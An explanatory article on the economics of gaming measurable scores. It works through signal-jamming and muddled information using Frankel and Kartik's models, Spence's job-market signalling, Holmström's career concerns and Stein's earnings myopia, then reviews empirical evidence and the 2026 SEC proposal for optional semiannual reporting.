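# Signal-jamming and muddled information when agents differ in ability to game

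## What a score reveals when people can raise it

In the economics of information, signal-jamming and muddled information describe what happens when one party judges another by a number that the other can raise. Banks use credit scores, and borrowers open or close accounts to improve them. Colleges use test results, and applicants buy coaching. Search companies rank websites by their text and metadata, and website owners rewrite both to rank higher.

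In *signal-jamming*, people put hidden effort into raising their scores, and whoever reads the scores expects this and discounts for it. People keep making the effort even though it fools nobody. Information is *muddled* when the reader of a high score cannot tell whether it reflects high quality or skill at raising scores.

If everyone raises a score by the same amount, the reader can subtract the inflation and lose no information. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is therefore too strong. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, attribute the loss of information to differences between people. In their account, studying to the test makes admissions less accurate only because some students have better access to test preparation than others.

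An *observer* sees a person's *score*, written x, and wants to infer a hidden *quality* from it. The *natural action*, written η, is the score the person would produce if nothing depended on the score. In the simplest models, it is also the quality. *Gaming* is anything that raises the score without raising the quality.

### Five test-takers

Suppose five students would score 400, 450, 500, 550 and 600 on an admissions test if the result had no consequences for them. An admissions officer wants to know these natural actions but sees only the scores the students get when a college place is at stake.

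| Student | Natural action | Score after an equal boost of 50 | Unequal boost | Score after the unequal boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 400 | 450 | 100 | 500 |
| Ben | 450 | 500 | 0 | 450 |
| Carl | 500 | 550 | 0 | 500 |
| Dora | 550 | 600 | 100 | 650 |
| Eve | 600 | 650 | 50 | 650 |

If every student takes the same preparation course and gains 50 points, their order and the gaps between their scores do not change. An officer who knows about the course can subtract 50 from each score to recover all five natural actions.

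When the boosts differ but still average 50, the average score is still 550. But Ana and Carl now both score 500, although their quality differs by 100 points. Dora has caught up with Eve, and Ben, who did no preparation, has dropped to last place. If the officer again subtracts 50 from each score, the group average is correct, but the estimate is wrong for every student except Eve.

### The arithmetic

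The score is x = η + g, where η is what the score would be without gaming and g is the amount of gaming. If g is the same for everyone and the observer knows it, the observer can subtract it from x to get η. If g varies across people and the observer cannot see each person's g, the observer has to estimate η from x, and two numbers describe how good that estimate is.

The *slope*, β, is how much the observer's estimate of quality rises when the score rises by one unit. It is the coefficient from a linear regression of η on x, Cov(x, η) / Var(x). *Informativeness*, R², is the share of the variance in quality that the score explains. It equals the squared correlation between x and η, and ranges from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one.

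When gaming is unrelated to quality, the two variances simply add up, and both numbers reduce to the same fraction:

β = R² = Var(η) / (Var(η) + Var(g))

The five students fit this case because their boosts, though unequal, are uncorrelated with their natural actions. The variance of quality is 5,000 and the variance of gaming is 2,000, so the fraction is 5,000/7,000, or about 0.71. The officer's best straight-line estimate starts at the average quality of 500, then adds 0.71 for each point a student scores above the average of 550 or subtracts 0.71 for each point below it. Ben, who scored 450, gets an estimate of 429, which is 21 points too low. Ana gets 464, which is 64 points too high. No straight-line rule does better on these data, even though Ben's estimate is too low because other students prepared.

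In a larger population where quality has a standard deviation of 10, the variance of quality is 100. If gaming has a standard deviation of 5, its variance is 25, and informativeness is 100/125, or 0.80. If the standard deviation of gaming rises to 10, informativeness falls to 100/200, or 0.50. The average amount of gaming has no effect on informativeness. Whether people add 3 points on average or 300, the score explains the same share of the variance in quality. The observer needs to know the average only to work out what constant to subtract.

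### How gaming and its reading settle down together

So far we have taken the boosts as given. In the model in Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019), people differ in their natural action and in a second hidden trait, *gaming ability* (γ), which governs how easily they can raise the score. "Ability" is a slightly narrow word for this trait, which Frankel and Kartik's 2020 slides say can include skill at manipulation, private gain from a better outcome and willingness to cheat. The score alone doesn't show whether someone who games a lot is clever, desperate or unscrupulous.

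How much will a given person game? Let *stakes*, written s, be what a person gains when the observer's estimate rises by one unit. An extra point of score raises the estimate by β, so it is worth sβ. Suppose that a boost of g costs g²/(2γ) in total, so that each further point costs more than the one before and the next point always costs g/γ. People keep adding points until the next one costs as much as it brings in, which happens at

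g = sβγ

Gaming therefore rises with the stakes, with gaming ability and with the slope. The slope, in turn, depends on how much gaming there is. When the observer trusts the score, people have more reason to game it, which makes it less trustworthy. The observer then trusts it less, and people gain less from gaming it.

This loop settles at an *equilibrium*, where people game optimally given how the observer reads the score, and the observer reads the score correctly given how people game. If the stakes and both variances are 1 and η and γ are uncorrelated, an observer who calibrates on data from before anything depended on the score starts with a slope of 1. People respond by adding γ points each, and a new regression gives a slope of 0.5. This halves the reward for gaming, so people game half as much, scores track quality more closely, and the next regression gives 0.8, followed by 0.61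 and 0.73. The swings shrink until the slope settles at about 0.68, the equilibrium value that Frankel and Kartik report for this case. Informativeness is also 0.68 because gaming and quality are unrelated here. Although nobody in this equilibrium is wrong about how much gaming goes on, the observer still cannot recover about a third of the variance in quality.

(An observer able to bind itself in advance to a slope of 0.59 would make more accurate decisions in this example, but a single lender or college among many competitors loses out by ignoring information it already has.)

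If everyone has the same gaming ability, the loop settles at a different equilibrium. Everyone adds the same sγ points, the observer subtracts them, and the slope stays at 1. No one gains from the effort, but anyone who stopped alone would look worse than she is by sγ points, because the observer would still subtract them. This is pure signal-jamming, which wastes people's effort without reducing the observer's information.

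Because of the feedback through the slope, making a metric somewhat harder to game can increase gaming. Gans and Kominers (2026) show this in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, where the market's "trust in the metric" plays the part of β. The increase occurs where evaluations set prices, such as wages or credit terms, and gameable variation initially dominates the metric, because trust then grows faster than the exposure to gaming shrinks. Where evaluations allocate a fixed number of places by rank, Gans and Kominers find that the same reform always reduces average gaming.

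### Spence's workers

An observer can learn everything even when people game by very different amounts. Spence (1973) described a labour market where this happens in *Job Market Signaling*, with the employer as the observer.

Workers in Group I produce 1 unit of value and workers in Group II produce 2. The employer cannot see productivity before hiring but can see education, which does not raise output in this example. Counting both money and strain, an amount y of education costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold and 1 to everyone else.

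If the threshold is 1.5, a Group I worker who goes for the higher wage ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than the 1 she can have with no education. A Group II worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than 1. So Group I gets no education, Group II gets exactly 1.5 units, and the employer's beliefs are right about every worker. Any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the workers equally well, but the higher it is, the less Group II ends up with. Perfect information also doesn't guarantee that people are better off. With half the workers in each group, an employer who couldn't observe education would pay everyone 1.5, and both groups would prefer that.

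If education earned nothing, nobody in this market would acquire any. The natural action is therefore zero for both groups, and all the variation in the score is gaming. Informativeness is still 1, because a worker's quality determines how much she games. This works because raising the score is always easier for people of higher quality, a condition economists call *single crossing*. The name comes from the graph of how workers trade education against wages, where the curves for two types of worker cross only once.

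This result requires education to cost better workers less, but that alone is not enough. Spence points out that if workers could get only one or three units of education, one unit would not set Group II apart, and three would cost its members more than they would gain in wages.

When education costs both groups the same, it cannot sort them. If the employer pays the average wage of 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone with less, everyone gets 0.4 units, for a net 1.1, and the employer learns nothing from it. The 50-point course was harmless because an equal boost preserves existing differences, but in Spence's market the groups' natural actions did not differ to begin with.

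Single crossing is a demanding condition because it has to hold at every score. Spence noted that random variation in signalling costs would keep the employer from telling workers apart perfectly. The same happens when two hidden traits determine one visible score, as with Dora and Eve. Dora's boost was twice Eve's, so under the formula g = sβγ her gaming ability γ is twice as high, say 2 to Eve's 1. At a score of 620, the next point costs Eve 20 and Dora 35, so Eve, the better student, has the advantage, as in Spence. At 650 the next point costs each of them 50. At 700 it costs Eve 100 and Dora only 75. Dora, the weaker student, can now raise her score at lower cost, so the observer can no longer take a higher score as proof of higher quality.

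### The claim and its limits

The arithmetic and Spence's example together show that a score loses information when gaming varies in a way that the observer cannot see and that quality does not determine. Both conditions matter. If the admissions officer knew how much preparation had added to each student's score, she could subtract 100 from Ana's and nothing from Ben's, and the inequality would do no harm. If preparation rose in step with natural action, the order of the scores would still match the order of quality. We can test this claim in real cases by asking what people gamed, how much their gaming differed, and what the score could still predict.

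The claim assumes that the observer wants to learn the natural action. Often the observer instead wants to predict a later outcome, such as success at college, which may be positively correlated with gaming ability. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) found that higher stakes in Brazil widened the score gap between rich and poor students but still made the scores more informative about college outcomes.

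Equal gaming can still be harmful. On a test that stops at 600 points, an equal boost of 50 would leave both Dora and Eve with the top score, and subtracting the boost would not separate them again. Frankel and Kartik call this loss "pooling at the top". An observer who does not know the size of a common boost can rank the people who share it but cannot compare them with people from another year or school. Similarly, ordinary letter grades do not separate a course's difficulty from its grading standards, according to *What Does A Grade Mean?* (Gans and Kominers, 2026). The equation x = η + g also assumes that gaming adds to the natural action. An applicant who submits a letter written entirely by a language model has replaced the natural action, so even an observer who knows exactly what happened cannot recover it by subtraction.

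## Holmström's manager who works to look talented

*Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) contains the best-known model of equal gaming, in which a manager works hard so that employers will think she is talented. She cares about this year's results because future employers will judge her by them, a motive economists call *career concerns*. Holmström wrote the paper in April 1982 for a birthday volume that was never published, and he changed almost nothing when he published it in 1999.

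### Fama's claim

Holmström was testing an idea of Eugene Fama's. The managers of a large company are mostly not the shareholders who bear its losses, so a manager on a fixed salary seems free to shirk. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that the job market can lower her later wages if she does, because this year's results are evidence about her talent and change what her present employer or the next one will offer her. In the extreme case, which he called "full ex post settling up", a manager who delivers one unit less than she was paid for loses one unit in total from her later wages.

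In Fama's main example, the interest rate is zero and a manager's expected output wanders at random from year to year, while her actual output also includes noise. Employers who forecast it correctly might take half of a one-unit shortfall out of her next wage, a quarter out of the wage after that, then an eighth, and so on. More noise spreads the deductions over more years, but they still add up to the full unit. Fama did not claim that this holds in every case. A manager close to retirement has too few wages left to lose, while a young economist may lose more in reputation from a weak article than the article's quality is worth to its publisher.

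Fama had no explicit model of how a manager chooses her effort. Holmström supplied one.

### The model

A manager's output in a given year is

x = θ + a + ε

where θ is her talent, a is her effort and ε is luck, which averages zero. Employers see only x. Nobody knows θ, not even the manager, but she and the employers start from the same normal distribution of what it might be. Everybody knows how much she dislikes effort. Nobody can write a contract that pays for output, so employers pay a fixed wage at the start of each year. Because they compete for her, the wage equals the output they expect, which is their estimate of her talent plus the effort they expect her to make.

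Output is the score here and talent is the quality. The natural action, η, is θ + ε, so output would be an imperfect measure of talent even if nobody made an effort. Effort counts as gaming because it raises output without raising talent, although employers value the output.

Employers cannot see her effort, but they know what it costs her and what she stands to gain, so they can work it out. Call the effort they expect a\*. They subtract it from output and compare the remainder with their old estimate of her talent, m:

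new estimate = m + β(x − a\* − m), where β = Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + Var(ε))

The slope β is the share of any surprise that employers put down to talent rather than luck. If the manager makes exactly the effort they expect, it has no effect on their estimate. One unit more would raise the estimate by β, and the next wage with it. She therefore adds effort until the last unit costs her as much as it brings in. If there is only one later wage, and she values next year's money as much as this year's, the first-order condition is

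g′(a) = β

where g(a) is the total cost of effort and g′(a) the cost of one more unit. Employers can solve the same equation, and its solution is a\*.

### Two years of work

Suppose the manager works for two years, and talent and luck have equal variances. Effort a has a disutility of a²/2, so its marginal disutility is a. Employers initially estimate her talent at 10. She makes no effort in the second year because she has no later wage to influence. In the first year β is 0.5, so her effort is 0.5 and her wage is 10.5.

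If she produces 12, employers subtract the expected 0.5 and get 11.5, which is 1.5 more than their old estimate. They credit half of that to talent, so their new estimate is 10.75, which is also her second wage.

If she secretly stops working in the first year, she saves 0.125, the cost of her effort. But her output drops by 0.5 while employers still subtract 0.5, so their estimate and her next wage are both 0.25 lower, and she loses twice what she saves. Working harder than expected would also leave her worse off, since raising effort from 0.5 to 1 costs another 0.375 and raises her next wage by only 0.25. Holmström compares her position to a rat race.

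If luck had three times the variance of talent, β and effort would both fall to 0.25. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows more generally that effort in this two-period version falls as output gets noisier and rises with uncertainty about talent.

The name "signal-jamming" came later, from Fudenberg and Tirole's *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (1986). In their model, a newcomer to a market uses its current profits to decide whether to stay, and an established firm preys on it to interfere with that inference. Holmström thought the name also suited his own approach. He noted that, unlike in older signalling models such as Spence's, noise hides the action and the person taking it needs no private information about herself. In 1989, Jeremy Stein applied the same logic to managers who borrow from next year's earnings.

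### Jamming that produces something

Unlike most gaming, the manager's effort is useful work. It costs her 0.125 and produces 0.5 units of output, which employers have already paid for in her first wage. If employers expected no effort and she made none, her two wages would total 20. With effort they total 20.5 on average, or 20.375 after the cost of effort.

The efficient level of effort is 1, where a little more effort would cost her exactly what it produces. If employers could count on that level, she would end up with 20.5. In this example, reputation alone leads her to exert half the efficient effort. If her 0.5 units had raised only measured output and not real output, employers would have gained nothing and the 0.125 that her effort cost her would have been wasted. Holmström's example of such waste is students who work hard for better grades when schooling has no productive value.

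Career concerns can also produce waste inside firms. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) said that these concerns can be strong enough to make bonuses unnecessary, and can be so strong that employees pander to their superiors.

### Effort over a career

In a longer career, effort this year affects every later wage. Suppose the manager works for four years and her talent never changes. With equal variances, employers estimate her talent by taking a plain average of their first guess and each output they have seen, minus the effort they expected that year. The first year's output therefore has a weight of 1/2 in the second year's wage, 1/3 in the third and 1/4 in the fourth.

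| Year | What one more unit of output adds to later wages | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1/3 + 1/4 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 4 | nothing | 0 |

She works slightly too hard in her first year and too little in every later one.

Retirement is only part of the reason for the decline. The managers in Holmström's model never retire, and their effort still falls towards zero because employers gradually learn how talented they are. If next year's money is worth 0.9 of this year's, and the variances are equal as before, effort is 1.56 in the first year and 0.53 in the tenth. By the tenth year employers have already seen nine outputs, so another one hardly changes their estimate. Fama's claim therefore fails when talent is fixed, because reputation no longer gives a manager a reason to work once everybody knows how good she is.

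To keep reputation at work, Holmström let talent drift by a random amount each year. Employers then never finish learning. Their uncertainty settles at the level where a year's drift adds as much as a year's output removes. If the variance of the drift is half the variance of luck, β settles at 0.5. One more unit of output then adds 0.5 to the next wage, 0.25 to the one after and 0.125 to the one after that, as newer results displace it. Without discounting, the total is 1 and effort is efficient, which is exactly Fama's settling up. If a manager values next year's money at a fraction δ of this year's, the condition for steady effort becomes

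g′(a) = δβ / (1 − δ(1 − β))

With δ at 0.9 and β at 0.5, effort is 0.82. Steady effort never exceeds the efficient level, but it gets closer when managers are more patient, talent drifts more and output is less noisy.

Employers usually know less about a new manager than they will in the steady state, so effort starts above its steady-state level and then falls. Holmström thought this fitted a study by James Medoff and Katharine Abraham in which younger workers tended to be more productive, though he did not find its evidence overwhelming.

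Some of the algebra in the published paper is wrong. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, pointed out that Holmström's first-order condition for fixed talent counts the current year's wage, which the manager has already been paid. In the two-year example, that condition would give an effort of 1.5 instead of 0.5. The general condition for drifting talent has one factor too many in each term, but the steady-state formula is correct. Without discounting, total pay over an endless career is infinite, so the best effort is undefined. Heinsalu instead defines the manager's choice as the solution of the first-order condition, adds some assumptions about the cost of effort, and finds that Holmström's results remain qualitatively the same.

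### Why employers lose no information

Employers in this model learn as much about talent as they would if nobody made any effort. In the two-year example, output explains half the variance in talent, and the other half remains unexplained because output also depends on luck.

Employers know how much effort to subtract because the cost of effort is public. Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, sets this cost at a²/(2γ) and lets γ differ between workers, but assumes each worker's γ is public knowledge, on the grounds that it reflects visible features of the job. In the two-year example, a manager with a γ of 2 would work twice as hard as one with a γ of 1, and employers would subtract twice as much from her output.

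Holmström also assumes that the manager knows no more about her talent than employers do, which guarantees that effort does not vary with talent. This assumption makes little difference in the two-year example. A manager who secretly knew her talent would still choose an effort of 0.5, because one more unit of output adds 0.5 to her next wage however talented she is. The assumption would matter if pay jumped at some point, for example if managers were promoted once the estimate of their talent passed 11. A manager who knew that she was just below that threshold would work harder than one who knew that she was far below it, and employers could no longer subtract the same amount from both managers' output.

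The result also depends on effort adding to output separately from talent. Gan and Li (2025), in *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns*, describe a project in which talent matters only if the worker makes an effort. If employers expect no effort, they learn nothing from success or failure, so the worker has no reputation to gain by trying. If they expect effort, success is a sign of talent and she has a reason to try. Effort here makes output more informative about talent, and the same project can settle into either pattern.

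Holmström also found that employers can lose information even when no one inflates a score. In the second half of his paper, managers propose investments, which are more likely to succeed if the manager is talented. An investment can raise or lower a manager's reputation, but on average it leaves it unchanged. A risk-averse manager therefore avoids the gamble by reporting that she found nothing worth investing in, and employers never see a result that would have helped them judge her talent.

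### If the cost of effort were private

Fama assumed that employers are unsure of both a manager's talents and her taste for taking it easy. Holmström kept the uncertainty about talent but removed the uncertainty about taste, and restoring it muddles the information.

Take the two-year example again, with the variances of talent and luck both equal to 1. Suppose that γ is 0 for half of the managers, who will make no effort at any wage, and 2 for the other half. It is unrelated to talent, and only the manager knows her own. Effort is βγ, so the variance of effort is β². If employers use the best straight-line estimate, the slope has to satisfy

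β = 1 / (2 + β²)

which gives about 0.45. The diligent half now make an effort of 0.91 and the others make none. Employers can only subtract the average, 0.45, from everyone. Of two managers with the same talent and the same luck, the diligent one gets an estimate 0.41 higher.

Informativeness falls from 0.50 to 0.45. The drop is small because, with luck affecting output, half of the variance in talent was already unexplained. If luck did not affect output, informativeness would fall from 1 to 0.68, the figure in Frankel and Kartik's example. Employers who expect to keep a manager for many years have less reason to mind the confusion, because a diligent manager will go on producing more and is worth a higher wage. Investors get no such benefit when a manager with hidden motives inflates an earnings report.

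## Stein's manager who borrows from next year's earnings

Holmström's manager impresses employers by doing useful work, whereas the manager in Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) gives up good investments to impress investors. She cuts spending that would have paid off later, so this year's earnings rise. Investors know she has this incentive and allow for it, but she cuts the spending anyway.

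### Permanent and transitory earnings

A firm's *natural earnings* are what it would earn if its manager never sacrificed the future for the present. In any year they are

natural earnings = z + v

where z is a permanent component and v a transitory one. The permanent component changes by a random amount each year and keeps that change. The transitory component, such as a windfall from one unusual order, is gone the next year. Neither the manager nor investors can see z and v separately.

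Investors mainly want to know z, because it carries over into every later year. In the terms used so far, z is the quality, natural earnings are the natural action and reported earnings are the score. The best forecast of future natural earnings is a weighted average of past ones, with the largest weight, α₀, on the current year. If k is the variance of the yearly change in z divided by the variance of v, then

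α₀ = √(k²/4 + k) − k/2

This is the same as the slope β in Holmström's model of drifting talent. If transitory shocks have twelve times the variance of permanent ones, k is 1/12 and α₀ is 0.25. An extra dollar of natural earnings this year then raises the forecast for every later year by 25 cents.

### The price of an extra dollar now

The manager can borrow from next year's earnings, adding b to this year's by giving up c(b) of next year's. She might sell an asset too early, or skip an investment that would have earned more than r, the return that shareholders require. She first gives up the projects that earn barely more than r, so the first dollar she borrows costs 1 + r next year. Each further dollar costs more, because she has to give up better projects. The firm is worth most when she borrows nothing.

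Investors cannot see b. If a firm spends less on looking after its clients, for example, its accounts may show only lower operating costs. Stein's other example is a firm that charges high prices now and loses customers later. By contrast, investors would notice if the firm failed to build a factory, and accounting rules make firms list research spending separately.

Each year the firm pays out its earnings as a dividend, and the manager then sells a fraction π of her shares at the market price and keeps the rest. Stein also reads π as the chance that a takeover forces her to sell, or as a measure of how much the firm depends on issuing new shares. She maximises

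e + πP + (1 − π)e′ / (1 + r)

where e is this year's reported earnings, P the share price and e′ next year's reported earnings.

One more borrowed dollar raises this year's dividend by a dollar. Investors cannot tell it from a natural dollar, so they raise their forecast for every later year by α₀. A stream of α₀ a year is worth α₀/r, so the price goes up by that amount, and the manager collects the gain on the fraction π that she sells. Next year's earnings fall by c′(b), the cost of the last dollar borrowed, but she bears this loss only on the shares she has kept. She stops borrowing when

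1 + πα₀/r = (1 − π)c′(b) / (1 + r)

which rearranges to Stein's result:

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀/r]

Suppose r is 0.10 and α₀ is 0.25, so an extra dollar of earnings raises the price by $2.50. Suppose also that natural earnings average $100 million and that borrowing $b million costs $(1.1b + 0.05b²) million the next year.

| Fraction sold (π) | Next year's cost of the last dollar | Return a hidden project must offer | Borrowed each year | Wasted each year |
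|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.10 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | $1.30 | 30% | $2.0 million | $0.2 million |
| 0.2 | $2.06 | 106% | $9.6 million | $4.6 million |

The waste is the return the firm gives up above the ordinary 10%. A manager who sells a fifth of her shares each year turns down hidden projects that would have doubled the firm's money.

She would do some of this borrowing even if investors ignored current earnings. With α₀ at zero and π at 0.2, the last dollar borrowed would still cost $1.375, because she sells a fifth of her shares before the repayment is due. The effect of current earnings on the share price raises that cost to $2.06.

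### Why she cannot stop

Investors know r, π and the cost of borrowing, so they can work out b. Since the manager borrows the same amount every year, they recover natural earnings with

natural earnings = reported earnings + c(b) − b

When π is 0.2, the manager adds $9.6 million to each year's earnings but loses $15.2 million because of what she borrowed the year before. After the first year, reported earnings are therefore $5.6 million lower than natural earnings. Investors add back the $5.6 million to get natural earnings exactly, so they forecast z as well as they would if she had never borrowed.

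All of the damage comes from lost investment. If investors expect natural earnings of $100 million a year, the firm is worth $1,000 million without borrowing. With borrowing, they expect to receive $94.4 million a year and value the firm at $944 million. The $9.6 million that shareholders received early, in the first year, makes up for only a small part of the $56 million difference.

Suppose the manager owns 1% of the firm and stops borrowing. Reported earnings come in $9.6 million below what investors expect. Investors can't tell why, so they attribute the shortfall to lower natural earnings and value the firm at $24 million less. She loses $96,300 in dividends and $48,100 on the shares she sells. Next year's higher earnings are worth $110,700 to her today, so she ends up $33,700 worse off. If investors instead trusted her never to borrow, she could gain the same $33,700 by secretly borrowing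 $9.6 million.

Stein compares the manager's situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. The manager and the investors would both prefer that she did not borrow and that they did not allow for it. But the investors' trust would not last, because she would profit from abusing it.

As with Holmström's manager, the correction is exact only because investors know her incentives, which here means knowing π.

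### Jensen's objection

Many economists thought that efficient markets ruled this behaviour out. If investors cannot be fooled systematically, a manager who sacrifices good projects only lowers her firm's share price, so she won't do it if she cares about that price. Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers behave myopically when they own little stock and their pay rewards accounting earnings, or when they misunderstand what determines share prices. On this view, the solution is to make managers care more about the share price.

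Stein's model implies the opposite of what Jensen argues. Its investors are rational and its manager understands them perfectly, yet the more she cares about today's stock price, the more future earnings she sacrifices. Jensen overlooks that investors respond to the borrowing they expect, and she cannot change that expectation by secretly borrowing less.

Jensen also cited a finding by John McConnell and Chris Muscarella that share prices outside the oil industry rose when firms announced higher investment. He took this to mean that investors valued long-term projects and that managers therefore had no reason to cut them. Stein agreed about investors but not about managers. If a manager accepts only projects that earn at least 106%, her announcement of one is excellent news, better than the same announcement from a manager who accepts anything above 10%. We should therefore expect share prices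 to rise when firms that invest too little announce a project, and the rise is no evidence about the projects they turned down and never announced.

Jensen also pointed to young companies such as the biotechnology firm Genentech, which had high share prices while investing heavily and losing money. Stein replied that investors learn little from the current earnings of a firm whose main product does not exist yet, so α₀ is low. If α₀ were 0.05 instead of 0.25, a manager with a π of 0.2 would give up $1.51 for the last dollar borrowed, not $2.06. A money manager told Stein that analysts of such firms joked that they ignored current earnings "until they turn positive". We can learn little about mature firms from start-ups, because investors watch mature firms' earnings more closely.

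It is harder to dismiss Jensen's argument that managers may waste money on projects that please them, and that pressure from the stock market may stop them. Steven Kaplan found that firms cut both costs and investment after leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company mostly with borrowed money. Jensen's followers could call this the end of waste, while Stein could call some of it the loss of good projects. Profits rise at first in both cases, so the accounts cannot settle the matter. Stein admitted that a direct test would be difficult, since managers have the most reason to cut the investments that are recorded worst in the accounts.

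Stein did offer one suggestive case, the semiconductor maker Analog Devices. By the end of 1984 it had put more than $28 million into small technology firms, whose ongoing losses did not appear in its income statement. In 1985 a change in accounting standards forced it to include those losses. Its yearly investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research spending kept growing. This fits a company that cared how spending looked in its earnings, though Stein wanted a broader study to see whether the case was typical.

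### Evidence from surveys, vesting dates and private firms

In the best-known survey, published in 2005, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal questioned several hundred American financial executives. Most said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research and advertising, to meet an earnings target. These answers are more credible because executives gain little by admitting this. But the answers only describe what executives would do and don't measure how much good investment firms lose.

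Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen came closer to observing π in a 2017 study. Chief executives receive some of their pay in shares that they cannot sell until a set date, when the shares *vest*. Boards usually fix these dates years in advance, so the dates are unlikely to depend on how good the firm's current projects are. The study found that firms' investment grew more slowly in quarters when more of the chief executive's shares were due to vest. Stein's formula predicts this slowdown when π rises, and the preset dates make it hard to attribute the slowdown to poor investment opportunities.

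John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared listed American firms with private firms of similar size in the same industries. The listed firms invested less and responded less to new opportunities. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news, which matches the role of α₀. The comparison is weaker evidence than the vesting dates because firms choose whether to list, and listed firms may differ from private ones in ways other than size and industry.

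None of these designs shows how much value myopia destroys. Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2026), in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, conclude that well-identified evidence of large losses in firms' long-term value is still limited. They cite a 2022 study by Edmans, Fang and Allen Huang that found modest long-run losses where managers had short-term price concerns.

Stephen Terry (2023) estimated how much the distortion costs the whole economy. He built a structural model of how managers and firms make decisions, chose its parameters to match real data, and computed what would happen without the pressure to hit targets. In his model, the pressure also restrains managers who would spend too much on research for their own benefit, so shareholders may want some pressure. Hellwig (2026) explains in *The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis* that short-termism of this kind is a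 problem for society only if firms ignore benefits that reach others, such as discoveries that competitors can build on. Terry therefore estimates a somewhat different loss from the one in Stein's model, where the manager harms her own shareholders.

### When a research cut carries information

Stein's manager knows no more about her firm's prospects than investors do, but Aghamolla, Fang and Fu study managers who know more. In their model, a firm's share price has fallen, and only its manager knows whether the cause is temporary or lasting. She can cut research to raise reported earnings. Reaching the same earnings is more costly for a firm with lasting damage, so the cut can distinguish the healthier firm, much as education distinguishes the better workers in Spence's model. The healthier firm still loses the research, but investors learn something they would not have learned from natural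 earnings alone.

The test uses a scandal from 2003, when American regulators began investigating several mutual fund families for illegal trading. Customers withdrew their money, which forced the funds to sell shares and put pressure on the share prices of companies for reasons unrelated to the companies' business. Using data from 2000 to 2006, Aghamolla and colleagues looked for firms that met or narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts by cutting research. On average this happened in 11.2% of cases. When the share of a firm owned by the implicated funds was one standard deviation higher, the firm was 16.4 percentage points more likely to do this.

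Investors reacted more favourably to earnings announcements that followed such cuts, but only at firms with at least median exposure to the implicated funds. Over the next twelve quarters, these firms' shares also did better than those of matched firms that were more likely to have lasting problems. Firms that beat forecasts by more than three cents a share showed no such link with research cuts, perhaps because their results were strong enough to convince investors.

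These results are good evidence that some research cuts carry information, but much weaker evidence that the cuts help the firm. Shares that fell because funds needed cash would tend to recover whether or not the firm cut its research, and Aghamolla and colleagues count the cut as a loss of real efficiency. They also find that the response to the scandal was stronger where managers had more reason to care about short-term prices, so signalling adds to Stein's mechanism without replacing it. Stein thought the two were complementary, and had published a signalling model of takeover threats in 1988.

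Hellwig also finds short-termism, but he disagrees with Stein more directly about its cause. In his model, efficient markets would lead successive owners of a firm to plan as if they were a single far-sighted owner. Short-termism appears when share prices depart from fundamental value, even though everyone is rational. The result is too much initial investment in individual firms, followed by the liquidation of some good projects when prices overreact to bad news. In Stein's model, firms invest too little even though the market prices everything correctly given what investors can see.

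The two results differ largely because of what buyers observe. In Hellwig's model, the price that new shareholders pay depends on the capital that the old ones invested, so nobody can cut investment in secret, as Stein's manager can. An efficient price protects investments that investors can see, but Hellwig's theorem does not cover hidden ones. Hellwig groups Stein's paper with explanations based on psychological biases, but that grouping does not fit Stein's model, in which neither the manager nor the investors make a mistake.

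### The dispute over quarterly reports

Critics of short-termism have long blamed the requirement that American companies report every three months. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has changed the required frequency before. According to its *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), it required quarterly figures on sales and revenue from 1946 to 1953, half-yearly reports from 1955 and fuller quarterly reports from 1970.

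Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam found that investment fell at firms that moved to more frequent reporting between 1950 and 1970. This supports critics of frequent reporting, although reports in that period contained much less than today's.

We can't tell from Stein's model alone how much would change if companies reported half as often. Managers would have fewer deadlines to meet, but investors would probably put more weight on each report, and that weight gives managers their reason to borrow from later earnings. Skipped client visits would be just as hard to see in a half-yearly report as in a quarterly one.

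On May 5, 2026, after President Trump had called for an end to mandatory quarterly reports, the SEC proposed making them optional. A company could file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones, and would still file an annual report. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (2026), SEC chairman Paul Atkins presented the change as a way to give companies flexibility and encourage more of them to go public and stay public. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC unveils proposal to allow for semiannual reporting* (2026) pointed out that companies could still publish quarterly earnings without filing the full report. If they did, much of the pressure to meet quarterly targets would remain.

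The SEC asked for views on reporting frequency in 2018 but took no further action. Investors mostly wanted to keep quarterly reports then, while many companies favoured half-yearly ones, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*. This time, Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, found that 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the plan as of August 8, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. Opponents had organised a letter-writing campaign, so the percentage does not measure general opinion. The CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, and two advisers' groups also objected, warning of wider information gaps and higher costs for advisers and their clients, according to Almazora's *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*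 (2026).

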